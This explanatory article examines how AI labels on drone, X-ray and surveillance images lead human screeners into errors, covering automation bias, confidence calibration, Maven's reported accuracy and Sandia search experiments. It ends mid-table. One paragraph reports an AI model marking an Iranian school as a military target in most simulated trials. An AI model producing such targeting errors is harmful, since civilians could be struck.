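# How AI labels on images lead security screeners to misidentify what they see

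## What does a screener see when an AI has already labelled the image?

Security screeners look at images to find threats or targets. They include airport baggage officers and people who monitor surveillance cameras, compare travellers' faces with their documents, or analyse pictures from drones and satellites. In many of these jobs, computer-vision software now processes the image before the screener sees it and adds annotations, which can be boxes, outlines, colours, scores or class names. The class name that the software gives an object is its label.

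The software sometimes labels an image wrongly, but a misidentification is an error in the screener's final answer. A screener may recognize that a label is wrong, and may also misread an image that the software labelled correctly or never processed. Research on labelled images examines how often screeners adopt the software's errors, and why.

### A school bus marked "military transport"

Suppose a drone films a road and sends one frame to an analyst. The frame shows a school bus, long and yellow with a row of windows. The software has drawn a red box around the bus and printed "military transport 0.62" above the box. The analyst has a few seconds to enter what the object is.

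The school bus example is invented and isn't based on a documented incident or experiment. It resembles an experiment in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* (Humr and Canan, 2024), in which 192 people played imagery analysts and viewed pictures that a simulated AI had annotated. The paper describes ambiguous scenes and overlapping annotations that can hide details of the picture, but it doesn't mention a school bus. The experiment also measured trust in the software rather than how accurately people identified things. The example doesn't represent the real strike on an Iranian school, which sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed to human error.

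A closer parallel to the software's error appears in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026), which describes neural networks that classified pictures of civilian trucks as military ones, an error that could lead a drone to strike a civilian vehicle. It also notes that armed forces do use civilian vehicles for military purposes. Calling a bus in a war zone "military transport" therefore isn't absurd, and an analyst who hesitates over the label isn't necessarily being foolish.

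### Four places where this happens

Airport baggage officers look at X-ray images, usually coloured by type of material. Objects in the images overlap and lie at odd angles. Software can draw a frame around a region that might contain explosives or a weapon, and the officer then clears the bag or sends it to be searched by hand. Nearly all the bags an officer sees are harmless.

With weapon-detecting cameras, software first searches live video for the shape of a gun. When it finds a possible match, it sends a still or a short clip to a screener, who decides whether to raise the alarm. The screener may not have been watching the camera until then, so the alert both draws their attention to the image and names what they are supposed to find there.

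In an identity check, the software compares a face with a passport photograph or with a list of wanted people, and returns "match" or a name, often with a similarity score. The screener has to judge whether two pictures show the same person, and hardly has to decide where to look.

Aerial and satellite imagery, the setting of the bus example, covers large areas in which objects are small and mostly only roofs are visible. Software is attractive here because there is so much imagery to review. *Beyond Targeting*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in which a team of 20 used the Maven Smart System, military software with AI tools that support decisions, to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Not all of that work involved looking at images, but if staff numbers fall by anything like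 that factor while the volume of imagery holds steady, each remaining analyst has far less time per image and is more likely to accept the label that comes with it.

### Where it is, what it is, and when to raise an alarm

Drawing the box around the bus is detection, in the narrow sense of locating an object, and naming what is inside it is classification. Engineers often use "object detection" for the two together. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding both the type and the location of objects. In the example, the software detected the bus correctly, since there is a vehicle inside the box, but classified it wrongly. Detection can also fail, when software frames a shadow or an empty patch of road, or gives an object no box at all.

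Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that the software can classify an object only if its digital library includes that kind of object. The screen does not show this limit. If the library contains "military transport" and "car" but no entry for school buses, no setting will make the software label a school bus correctly. Labels can also be wrong for other reasons.

The number beside the name is the confidence score. A typical classifier computes a score for every class it has, and the display shows the class with the highest one. If the bus scored 0.62 for "military transport" and 0.30 for "bus", the screener would see only "military transport" and 0.62. The software calculates this score, which may never have been checked against a count of correct and incorrect labels, so 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean that such labels are right 62 per cent of the time. Some displays omit the score.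 Humr and Canan, for instance, showed their participants no confidence rating.

The red box appears only when a score reaches the alarm threshold, the lowest score at which the software alerts the screener. The bus gets a box at a threshold of 0.50 but not at 0.70, even though the software does the same calculation on the same frame. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a lower one lets fewer real threats pass without an alarm but produces more alarms about harmless things. The absence of a box is therefore less informative than it may seem. It means only that no alarm class reached the threshold for that object, which the software may have scored just below the threshold or never detected.

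A display can also show that the classification is uncertain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the defence manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes such a display for a submarine's periscope. A harpoon on a fishing boat raises the boat's score for the military class, and neither "military" nor "civilian" scores high enough for a clear decision. The screen then warns the operator that the software needs help with the classification. The scenario is hypothetical, but the boat, like the bus, is a civilian object with one feature that pushes the score towards the wrong class. Unlike the drone analyst, who is given a definite classification, the submarine's operator is told that the classification is unresolved.

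### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

To enter the right name for the bus, the analyst needs both good eyesight and what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The usual definition comes from Mica Endsley, and *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) adopts her 1988 wording. Situation awareness has three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the elements of a situation, at level 2 comprehends what they mean, and at level 3 projects what they will do in the near future. A meta-analysis by Endsley, which the National Academies cite, found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

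For the bus, level 1 means noticing the vehicle, its yellow paint and windows, and anything else in the frame, such as a group of small figures at the roadside or a lorry parked behind. The red box helps the screener notice the vehicle, but not the figures or the lorry.

At Level 2, the analyst goes from seeing a long yellow vehicle with windows to understanding that it is a school bus collecting children. The label affects this step because it supplies an interpretation before the analyst has formed one. An analyst can see the paint and windows clearly and still conclude that this is a requisitioned bus with soldiers in it. Asking the analyst to look more carefully would not obviously help, since they already saw the vehicle correctly.

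At level 3, the two interpretations lead the screener to expect different events. A screener who sees a school bus expects it to stop at the next corner for children to get on or off, while one who sees a military transport expects it to drive on to a base or unload troops. Decisions about what to do next depend on these expectations, so an error at level 2 can cause harm some time after the screener has moved on to another image.

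The National Academies also observe that people and software have different sensors and sources of input, and probably quite different models for interpreting them, so their interpretations can easily differ. The software in the example has the pixels of one frame, while the analyst may know that it is eight in the morning on a school day and that this road leads to a village. But the software may have compared the vehicle with thousands of examples, and the analyst may never have seen a military bus, so either could be wrong when they disagree.

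For teams, the National Academies add the requirement that each member have the information they need. Suppose the analyst recognises the bus at once but goes on to the next frame without changing the label. The analyst's own situation awareness is fine, but a colleague who opens the map an hour later sees a military transport on it.

### Relying too much and relying too little

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes automation bias as the tendency of users to rely too much on AI systems. The natural standard for "too much" is the software's accuracy, so a person shows automation bias by relying on software more than its accuracy warrants. Adopting one wrong label therefore doesn't prove bias. If the software were right about blurred vehicles 98 times in 100 and the analyst alone only 80 times, it would be sensible for the analyst to follow the software, even though this would sometimes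 lead to an error. The case of the bus looks like bias because the contrary evidence, the yellow paint, was in plain view.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person accepts what the system presents without weighing conflicting information, including what they can see for themselves. The analyst who enters "military transport" for a visibly yellow school bus makes this error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gives no indication. The analyst could make this error in the same frame by passing over a real military lorry behind the bus because the software hasn't put a box around it.

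Why people defer to a system's label is less settled than the vocabulary suggests. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point chiefly to the habit of solving problems with as little mental effort as possible. They also describe "moral buffering", in which someone defers to a system so that they can share the responsibility if things go wrong. These explanations call for different remedies, because more time per image might help a hurried analyst but would do little for one who would rather not be responsible for the decision.

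Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject advice from software that they should have followed. *A Quantum Decision Approach for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024) summarises mixed evidence on whether people do this. Early work by the psychologist Paul Meehl showed that people preferred human judgement to statistical models, though such models later beat human experts by about ten per cent on average. In six later experiments, Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. The exception was experts in forecasting, who relied on the algorithm less and did worse as a result. Most of this work concerned predictions and estimates, and it may not apply to someone looking at an image, who can check the advice against direct evidence. But the result for experts suggests that professional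 screeners may also err by trusting AI labels too little.

The two faults can also follow one another. *A Quantum Probability Approach to Improving Human–AI Decision Making* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2025) notes from earlier research that errors on tasks that look easy to a person can severely damage trust in automation. A school bus is easy for a person to recognise, so an analyst who has just seen the software label one a military transport may well discount its next label, even if that label is correct.

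### Seeing better, or saying "target" more readily

If screeners catch more targets after an agency introduces labels, they may have become better at telling targets from harmless objects, or they may just be calling more things targets. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, distinguishes between these explanations.

The theory assumes that every image gives the screener some amount of evidence for a target. Harmless images give less on average and images with targets give more, but both vary, so that the two bell curves overlap. The screener answers "target" whenever the evidence passes a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Two measured rates are enough to estimate both. The hit rate H is the share of real targets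 that the screener calls targets, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of non-targets that the screener calls targets. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A screener who can't tell targets from non-targets at all has a d′ of 0. A positive c means reluctance to say "target", and a negative c means readiness.

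Take an invented group of screeners who examine vehicles first without labels and then with them.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With labels | 0.90 | 0.22 | 2.05 | −0.25 |

With labels, the screeners' hit rate has gone up by ten points, but their sensitivity is very slightly lower. They find more military vehicles because their criterion has moved from mild reluctance to mild readiness to call a vehicle military. If 100 vehicles in every 1,000 are military, the screeners now find ten more of them and wrongly call another 108 civilian vehicles military. Without any software, an instruction to be less cautious would have brought them to the same hit rate of 0.90 at their original sensitivity of 2.12, with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 instead of the 0.22 they reached with labels.

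This need not happen, because a label from accurate software is additional evidence, and a screener who gives it the right weight should end up with a higher d′. Whether real screeners do so has to be tested. Calculating d′ in this form assumes that the two curves have the same spread, and in a small test a difference between 2.12 and 2.05 could easily be due to chance. An average over many images also hides a label's effect on any single image. The label "Military transport" on the bus makes the analyst more likely to say "target", while a missing box on the lorry makes that answer less likely, and across a whole test the two effects can partly cancel.

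### Three things that can follow a wrong label

The analyst may correct the label by entering "school bus". Correction is the usual argument for involving a person, but it is only one of nine roles that Humr and colleagues (2024), drawing on work by Crootof and colleagues, list for a person in such a decision. Others include bearing liability and slowing the process.

The analyst may instead accept the software's wrong label and misidentify the object. Nobody can tell from a single frame whether the label caused the error, because the picture may have been so poor that the analyst would have entered "military transport" anyway. The label's effect can be measured by comparing how often screeners make the error when they see the same frame with and without the label.

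A screener can also correct a wrong label but miss something more important elsewhere in the image. The analyst notices that the label is wrong and spends eight seconds opening the menu, finding the right class, entering "school bus" and perhaps adding a note. During that time, the lorry behind the bus, a military vehicle with no box around it, drives out of the picture. Similarly, an airport officer may work out that the framed object is a hair dryer and send the bag on with a knife in the other corner. A test that scores only the answer about the bus would count the analyst's frame as a success.

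## Why can an AI call a school bus a military transport?

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and picks the one whose examples look most like the picture. It can label a school bus a "military transport" because the list has no better class, or because the picture emphasizes features that buses share with army lorries. The label may also be correct under a different definition from the analyst's, or it may be out of date.

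### From scores to a label

Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers give the network images that people have already named, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the output favours the right name for most of them. The trained network calculates one raw score per class for each new picture. A high score means the picture shares many features with that class's training examples.

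Raw scores can be any number, including negative ones, so they would mean little on a screen. Many classifiers convert them to percentages with a formula called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for all classes:

share of class i = e^(score of class i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

A hypothetical classifier with only the classes car, truck and military transport gives a picture of the school bus raw scores of 0.5, 2.0 and 2.4. Military transport gets the largest share of the probability, 55 per cent, and becomes the label. If the list also included "bus" and the picture scored 4.0 for it, the label would be "bus".

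| Class | Raw score | e^score | Share without "bus" | Share with "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 1.65 | 8% | 2% |
| Truck | 2.0 | 7.39 | 37% | 10% |
| Military transport | 2.4 | 11.02 | 55% | 15% |
| Bus | 4.0 | 54.60 | not on the list | 73% |

The picture and its raw score for military transport haven't changed. That class drops from 55 to 15 per cent only because the shares must add up to 100 and a better-fitting class now takes most of the total. To add a bus class to this sort of classifier, engineers have to collect pictures of buses and retrain the network, which would probably shift the other scores a little too.

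Softmax also discards how high the scores were overall, which the analyst might want to know. Subtracting 8 from each of the three original scores gives −7.5, −6.0 and −5.6, but the formula still produces 8, 37 and 55 per cent. Scores that low might come from a picture that hardly resembles any of the training examples, yet the analyst would see the same percentages. The 55 per cent means only that "military transport" scored higher than two other names, not that the vehicle looks much like a military transport.

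Some detectors avoid the forced choice by scoring each class separately, so an object that scores low in every class gets no label. That works for an object unlike anything on the list. It helps less with a school bus, because its large body and heavy wheels may well give it a high score as a truck or a military transport if the network was never trained to distinguish those from buses.

Class lists cause trouble in peaceful settings too. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (Meyer, Kun and colleagues, 2024) describes running object detection on paintings in the National Gallery of Denmark. The researchers began with the 80 classes of COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, and the software labelled a female warrior's shield a handbag. In an earlier test on Picasso's lithographs of a bull, a detector trained on COCO recognised only three and labelled them "cow", because COCO has no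 class for bulls. The software also labelled some old books as suitcases. A missing class can't explain that error, because COCO includes books. Meyer and colleagues suspected a bias towards modern objects.

For the paintings, the team used a vision-language model, a network that learns from images and text together. The user writes a list of class names, and the model finds the one that best matches each part of the picture. This model accepted up to 120 names, which the team chose from an art index of more than 28,000 concepts, and it labelled even Picasso's most abstract bulls correctly. A person writing a list for a military system will probably start with tanks. They could add "school bus" in seconds, but they would have to think of it before the model is used.

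A list of labels can also be too coarse for the distinction that matters. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven Smart System, described an early case in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The aim had been to tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft found subclasses too hard to identify and cut its list to two labels, people and vehicles. On that list a school bus is a "vehicle", which is correct but doesn't distinguish it from a military transport. Manson stresses that the case doesn't represent today's algorithms.

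### Misread pictures, different categories and old records

If the software's list of labels includes "bus" and it still prints "military transport" over a school bus, it has made a perceptual error. The features of the picture led it to the wrong label. More training images, a sharper camera or a second view of the vehicle might prevent this.

None of these would help when the software and the analyst classify vehicles differently. This can happen because the software's list of classes lacks "bus", or because classifiers learn from appearance while a military analyst often cares about use. If an army requisitions the school bus and fills it with soldiers, software that labels it "bus" is right about its appearance, and an analyst who watched the soldiers board is right to enter "military transport". Conversely, an old army lorry that a farmer buys to carry hay still looks military but has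 a civilian use. Whether either label is wrong depends on what the agency meant by the class, and the people who labelled the training images may never have received a definition.

A correct label can also leave out the information that matters most. In 2019, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed near a US raid in Syria, and helicopters then struck it, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). A survivor says that he and his two companions, who died, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Nobody disputes that the object was a vehicle, but the label "vehicle" couldn't show who was inside.

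Labels also go out of date. An analyst or a program may correctly mark a bus as a military transport in March, and the mark may still be on the map in September, when the bus is back on its school run. Buildings change use too. The coordinates for the strike on the school at Minab reportedly came from outdated intelligence (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026), although AI's role remains unresolved (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). A better classifier doesn't correct an old record unless somebody runs it on a new picture and replaces the entry.

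Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of simulated trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). That rate is alarming, but it doesn't show why the model made the error. The model could have misread an image, relied on an old description of the site, or applied too broad an idea of what a military target is. Engineers would have to fix each of these differently.

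### Unusual angles and too few pixels

In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated 3D computer models of familiar objects and tested whether Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, could still recognise them. It recognised a school bus in its normal position, but labelled the same bus a garbage truck or a punching bag when it was turned to odd angles. It also labelled a real photograph of an overturned bus a snowplough. The team estimated that, for objects recognised in their usual poses, the classifiers they tested got 97 per cent of all possible poses wrong.

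The result is relevant to drones and satellites, even though Inception-v3 is an old network and most of those poses would never occur on a road. A view from straight above is also an unusual angle for a network trained mainly on street-level photographs. That angle hides the lettering on the side of the bus and the row of windows, which is probably the best clue that the vehicle is a bus. Only a long rectangle is visible, and some school buses have white roofs rather than yellow ones.

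The rectangle may also be very small. A bus twelve metres long and two and a half metres wide covers about 40 pixels by 8 in an image where each pixel spans 30 centimetres of ground. If each pixel spans a metre, the bus covers only about 12 pixels by 2 or 3, and an army lorry of similar size covers nearly the same area. Manson told Democracy Now! that the difference between two objects in drone video can be as little as three pixels. She said practised screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket in such footage, but the early algorithms couldn't.

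Newer models do better, but their accuracy varies. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested a vision-language model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. Without giving it special training, they asked it to name each vehicle's function, such as armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and only 45 per cent on the third. The researchers link the differences to the quality of the videos.

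These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, since the videos were public and could have been among the images it learned from. The test also used only military vehicles, so it doesn't measure how often the model would give a civilian bus a military name. It does show that a single average is a poor guide to how the model will perform on a particular video. A screener who learned to trust the software on the 88 per cent video would have no obvious reason to stop trusting it when the feed switched to the 45 per cent one, apart from noticing that the picture had got worse.

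### Backgrounds and borrowed parts

A network learns whatever distinguishes the classes in its training images, which may not be the object itself. If most pictures of military transports show dirt tracks and most pictures of buses show city streets, a dirt track can raise the score for "military transport". The network would then be more likely to mislabel a school bus on an unpaved village road.

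A similar problem seems to have affected Maven. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The algorithms also had trouble with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. According to the review, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so it would be expensive to cover every landscape and kind of damage in advance. Clothing, light and camera angle could also have differed in the Philippines, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

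Alblas and colleagues provide more direct evidence that models encode the surroundings. A vision-language model represents a picture as a long list of numbers, which mixes the main object with everything around it. The team calculated the average list for each class of vehicle and subtracted it from each picture's list, to remove most of the vehicle and leave the scene. The remaining numbers grouped the military pictures by their surroundings. This shows that the model had information about the background that could influence a label, but not that the background caused any particular error. Alblas and colleagues want to use such groups to search automatically for systematic errors.

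An AI may also mislabel a school bus because of how its surface looks. Meyer and colleagues cite research which found that computer vision tends to rely on texture where people rely more on shape. If a school bus is covered in dried mud, a person can still easily see that it is a bus, but a network that depends on texture might respond mostly to the mud.

Other confusions arise because manufacturers build some military and civilian vehicles alike. Maksimovic, Bohdanets and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-Cognitive Tunnelling Neural Networks for Military-Civilian Vehicle Classification and Sentiment Analysis*, point out that many military trucks share their chassis and the general look of their cabs with civilian ones, citing Iveco, Tatra and Kamaz as examples. Manufacturers also build many North American school buses on truck chassis.

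To study the confusion, Maksimovic and colleagues added 1,860 images of military vehicles to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs whose ten classes include automobile and truck but not bus. They compared a conventional network with one that used a formula from quantum physics. Both networks labelled some civilian trucks as military. The quantum-inspired network's errors mostly involved trucks that resembled military vehicles, while the conventional network's errors included two trucks with white cabs, an unlikely colour for military trucks. The team also suspect that red can mislead a network. Some of their training pictures showed tanks and artillery firing with a red flame, and a network that learned to associate red with weapons might label a fire engine as military.

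The resemblance between the trucks is well supported, because anyone can check it by looking at them. The other claims are tentative because the test set held few military images, the researchers themselves judged which errors made sense, and they ran no human trial. The experiment therefore can't establish that people would confuse the same vehicles. Maksimovic and colleagues call the work exploratory and say human trials are still needed.

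### The accuracy figures for Maven

Laboratory tests don't show how often deployed military systems make mistakes. The figures journalists quote most often are for Maven, and they are older than they appear.

The earliest report, published by Defense One (2017) in December 2017, covered Maven's first field trial, which used video from a small ScanEagle drone in the Middle East. A few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. After just over a week and several software updates, it reached about 80 per cent. A 2026 article in Lawfare, however, reports that the early detections were wrong more than half the time.

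Another 60 per cent figure comes from a Bloomberg report that other outlets were quoting by April 2024. In the version that Nordot carried, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent, or 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the same report, adds that the human figure was for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. It also says that the training data was weighted heavily towards deserts and that the success rate fell elsewhere.

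Livingstone repeated the "roughly 60%" figure in March 2026, during the war with Iran, and credited it to Defense Department data. Bloomberg had already published the same number, so it is probably the same result and at least two years old. Manson says the algorithms improved, particularly while the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the software in use in 2026 was.

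The percentages also do not all measure the same thing. Being able to "identify a tank 60 per cent of the time" most naturally means finding 60 tanks out of every 100. "Wrong more than half the time" describes precision, the share of the software's target labels that are correct. Both can be true of the same system. If it finds 60 of 100 tanks and also labels 90 other objects "tank", only 60 of its 150 labels are right, a precision of 40 per cent.

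To judge the label on the school bus, the analyst needs to know what share of civilian buses the software labels as military, which neither number measures. A confusion matrix, a table of how often each true class receives each label, gives that share. A system could label about 95 per cent of all vehicles correctly and still mislabel every school bus if the test included few of them.

### Why a score of 0.90 can be right half the time

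The confidence score gives the analyst a number for the vehicle on the screen instead of an average, but that number can be too high. Engineers call a score calibrated if it matches the share of correct labels, so that about 80 per cent of labels scored about 0.80 are right. If 200 labels in a test score about 0.90 but only 140 (70 per cent) are right, the software is overconfident.

Training can make a network overconfident. The usual procedure penalises the network for every training image on which the correct class gets less than 100 per cent. Once the network labels nearly all those images correctly, it can still reduce the penalty by making its raw scores larger. Doubling the three scores from the earlier example, to 1.0, 4.0 and 4.8, raises the share for military transport from 55 to 68 per cent without changing the ranking of the classes or adding any information about the bus.

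Engineers can partly undo this by dividing all the raw scores by a constant, chosen so that the percentages match the model's accuracy on a set of test images. If the constant is 2, military transport falls from 55 to 45 per cent. It is still the top class, but if the alarm threshold is 50 per cent, the red box around the bus disappears. Whether screeners get an alert can therefore depend on an adjustment that most of them would never hear about.

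The adjustment works only for images like those in the test set. Suppose engineers had adjusted the scores of Alblas and colleagues' model using the two better videos, so that the scores averaged about 0.85. The model was right 45 per cent of the time on the poor video, so if its scores stayed that high there, they would be nearly twice what they should be.

Calibration can also fail when military vehicles are rarer than they were in the test set, even if the pictures are just as clear. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and the software labels 90 of the military ones and 10 of the civilian ones "military transport" with a score of 0.90. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 90 of those 100 labels are right. The agency then uses the software on a road with 200 military and 1,800 civilian vehicles. At the same rates, 18 military and 18 civilian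 vehicles receive that label and score, so the label is right only half the time. Only the prevalence, the share of inspected objects that are targets, has changed, falling from 50% to 10%.

Even a score calibrated on the right road, with the right mix of traffic, is accurate only on average across many kinds of vehicle. Alcorn's classifier gave scores above 0.9 to the wrong labels "garbage truck", "punching bag" and "snowplough".

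## How do boxes and labels change what a screener notices?

The red box is the brightest thing in the school bus frame, so the analyst probably looks there first. They may then glance over the rest of the road, read "military transport", and work out what is happening in the picture. An annotation can mislead them at each of these steps. The evidence is fairly good for the first two and thin for the last.

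### A bright box attracts attention

Level 1 of situation awareness is perceiving what is there. At this level, a bright cue may hold a person's attention so strongly that they overlook things they would otherwise have seen, which researchers call attentional tunnelling. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software marks suspicious spots on scans. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony, Okano and colleagues, 2022) summarises findings that these marks can draw doctors away from other important details or lead them to stop searching too soon, especially when few patients have the disease.

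The US Army, which plans to put AI target cues on soldiers' displays, has the same concern. In *Intelligent squad weapon*, Geuss, Larkin and colleagues (2019) discuss how a weapon sight should present such cues and which perceptual processes designers can use. A later article by many of the same researchers, in the journal DSIAC (2020), identifies critical gaps to close before soldiers and these displays can work well together. Gardony and colleagues built on this work by experimentally comparing a yellow bounding box, a soft yellow glow around the person, and no highlight. Earlier studies had found that soft highlights helped people search still images, and researchers hoped they would distract less than a box.

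Forty male soldiers on active duty wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded an entry point. In each trial a computer-generated soldier walked towards them among civilians, and they decided from his camouflage pattern whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each participant completed 24 trials with each kind of display while an eye tracker recorded where he looked. To imitate imperfect software, the researchers gave every civilian in the street a one-in-three chance of being highlighted too.

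The highlights made little difference. Participants didn't look at the approaching soldier any sooner with a highlight than without one, and they made about as many friend-or-foe errors. They reported 87.5 per cent of the civilians in the windows, and this didn't drop notably when either highlight was on. With the box, they let the soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 metres without a highlight.

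Participants showed a hint of tunnelling only with the glow. They reported 90 per cent of the civilians in the windows who appeared regardless of where the participant was looking, but 81 per cent of those who appeared while the participant was looking at the approaching soldier. Gardony and colleagues treat this result as tentative. The glow also seemed to flicker. Several participants said it hurt their eyes, and they rated it more frustrating than having no highlight.

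These results are weak evidence that boxes are harmless. The approaching soldier always came from one of four places, and the civilian always appeared in one of four windows, moved about, and turned up in some 80 per cent of trials, so participants could learn where to look without the highlights. They may also have learned to ignore the highlights, because three or four civilians were usually highlighted along with the soldier, which means only 20 to 25 per cent of highlights were correct. An analyst looking at a drone frame doesn't know in advance where to look, and probably has software that is right more often.

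### Searching for a T among Ls

A simpler task shows more clearly what happens outside the box. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, ran five experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Each picture showed ten grey shapes on a cloudy background. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly centred, and the other shapes had an off-centre crossbar that made them look a little like an L. The participants were online workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small jobs, and were paid two dollars. They saw 120 pictures, 72 of which contained one T, and answered "target present" or "target absent" for each.

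Experiment 1 had no boxes. The 37 participants whose data the researchers kept found about 74 per cent of the Ts and responded correctly to 80 per cent of all pictures.

In the other experiments, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning algorithm had supposedly identified as a T. The algorithm didn't exist. The researchers placed the boxes themselves, which let them decide exactly how often the "software" was wrong and in what way. There were three kinds of error:

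- A wrong box marked an L in a picture that had no T.
- An unmarked target was a T in a picture that had no box.
- A misplaced box marked an L while the real T sat unmarked elsewhere in the picture.

Experiment 2 divided 208 participants into six groups, whose boxes were correct between 50 and 95 per cent of the time. The three kinds of error were equally common. Participants' accuracy rose with the accuracy of the boxes, and even boxes that were right only half the time seemed to help. Their scores look less impressive beside what a person would get by answering "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" whenever there isn't. The last column below gives that score, calculated from the number of pictures of each kind.

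| Boxes correct | Participants' accuracy | Accuracy from obeying the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

Participants did 20 points better than someone who always followed the boxes would have done when the boxes were right half the time, but no better when they were right 95 per cent of the time. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would see it rise with every improvement in the software, and might not notice that its screeners had stopped contributing anything.

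Participants in this task did worst on targets that the boxes left unmarked. In the frame with the school bus, that target would be the military lorry parked behind. When the boxes were 90 per cent correct, participants gave the right answer for 89 per cent of the pictures with a wrong box, but found only 52 per cent of the unmarked Ts. With less accurate boxes they found more of the unmarked Ts, 66 per cent when the boxes were 70 per cent correct and 67 per cent when they were 80 per cent correct. All three rates for unmarked Ts are below the 74 per cent that people found with no boxes.

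This is partly because the two errors take different amounts of work to discover. A participant can reject a wrong box by examining one shape, but may have to examine up to ten to find an unmarked T, with nothing to suggest that the effort is worthwhile. Even with the easier check, though, participants accepted significantly more wrong boxes when the boxes were 95 per cent correct than when they were 50 per cent correct.

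Performance also varied with people's beliefs about the software. In the group whose boxes were right half the time, participants who overestimated the boxes' accuracy answered 67 per cent of the wrongly annotated pictures correctly, while those who estimated it correctly scored 85 per cent. It isn't clear which came first, because overestimating the software may lead people to search less, but missing its errors also leads them to overestimate it.

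### Which errors people stop looking for

The 587 participants in Experiment 3 saw different mixtures of errors. When the software's only errors were wrong boxes, participants gave the right answer for 78 per cent of them at 70 per cent box accuracy, 74 per cent at 80 per cent accuracy and 64 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy. When its only errors were unmarked targets, participants found 48, 43 and 37 per cent of those targets at the same three accuracy levels. Both rates fell as the software improved, but the declines were small enough to be due to chance.

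Most participants caught nearly every wrong box, but a minority caught hardly any. When 70 per cent of the boxes were correct, five people accepted all or almost all of the wrong ones. When 90 per cent were correct, eleven people did, about a third of the group. Very few people were therefore close to the average of 64 per cent. A supervisor who wanted to reduce these errors would first need to find out who was making them.

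Response times suggest that people accepted wrong boxes and missed unmarked targets for different reasons. Those who accepted a wrong box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably hadn't looked closely at the shape inside. People who missed an unmarked T spent about as long on the picture as people who found it, so they had apparently searched and failed. This complicates the idea that boxes cause misses by cutting the search short. Some participants may have searched the whole picture less carefully, or given up after about as long as luckier ones took to find the T.

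The mix of errors also mattered when the boxes were 90 per cent correct. Participants caught 89 per cent of the wrong boxes when these made up two-thirds of the errors, but 50 per cent when they made up only one-third. They also found more of the unmarked Ts in the first case, 44 per cent against 26, although that difference might be due to chance. Perhaps wrong boxes remind people that the software can fail, because they are easier to notice than missing ones.

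Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether instructions could help, using the same mixture of errors as Experiment 2. In Experiment 4 (303 participants), the researchers told people which pictures were most important to get right. In Experiment 5 (300 participants), they told people which software errors to look out for. The table shows the share of unmarked Ts each group found.

| Instruction | Boxes 70% correct | 80% correct | 90% correct |
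|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures matter equally | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Pictures with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Pictures without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
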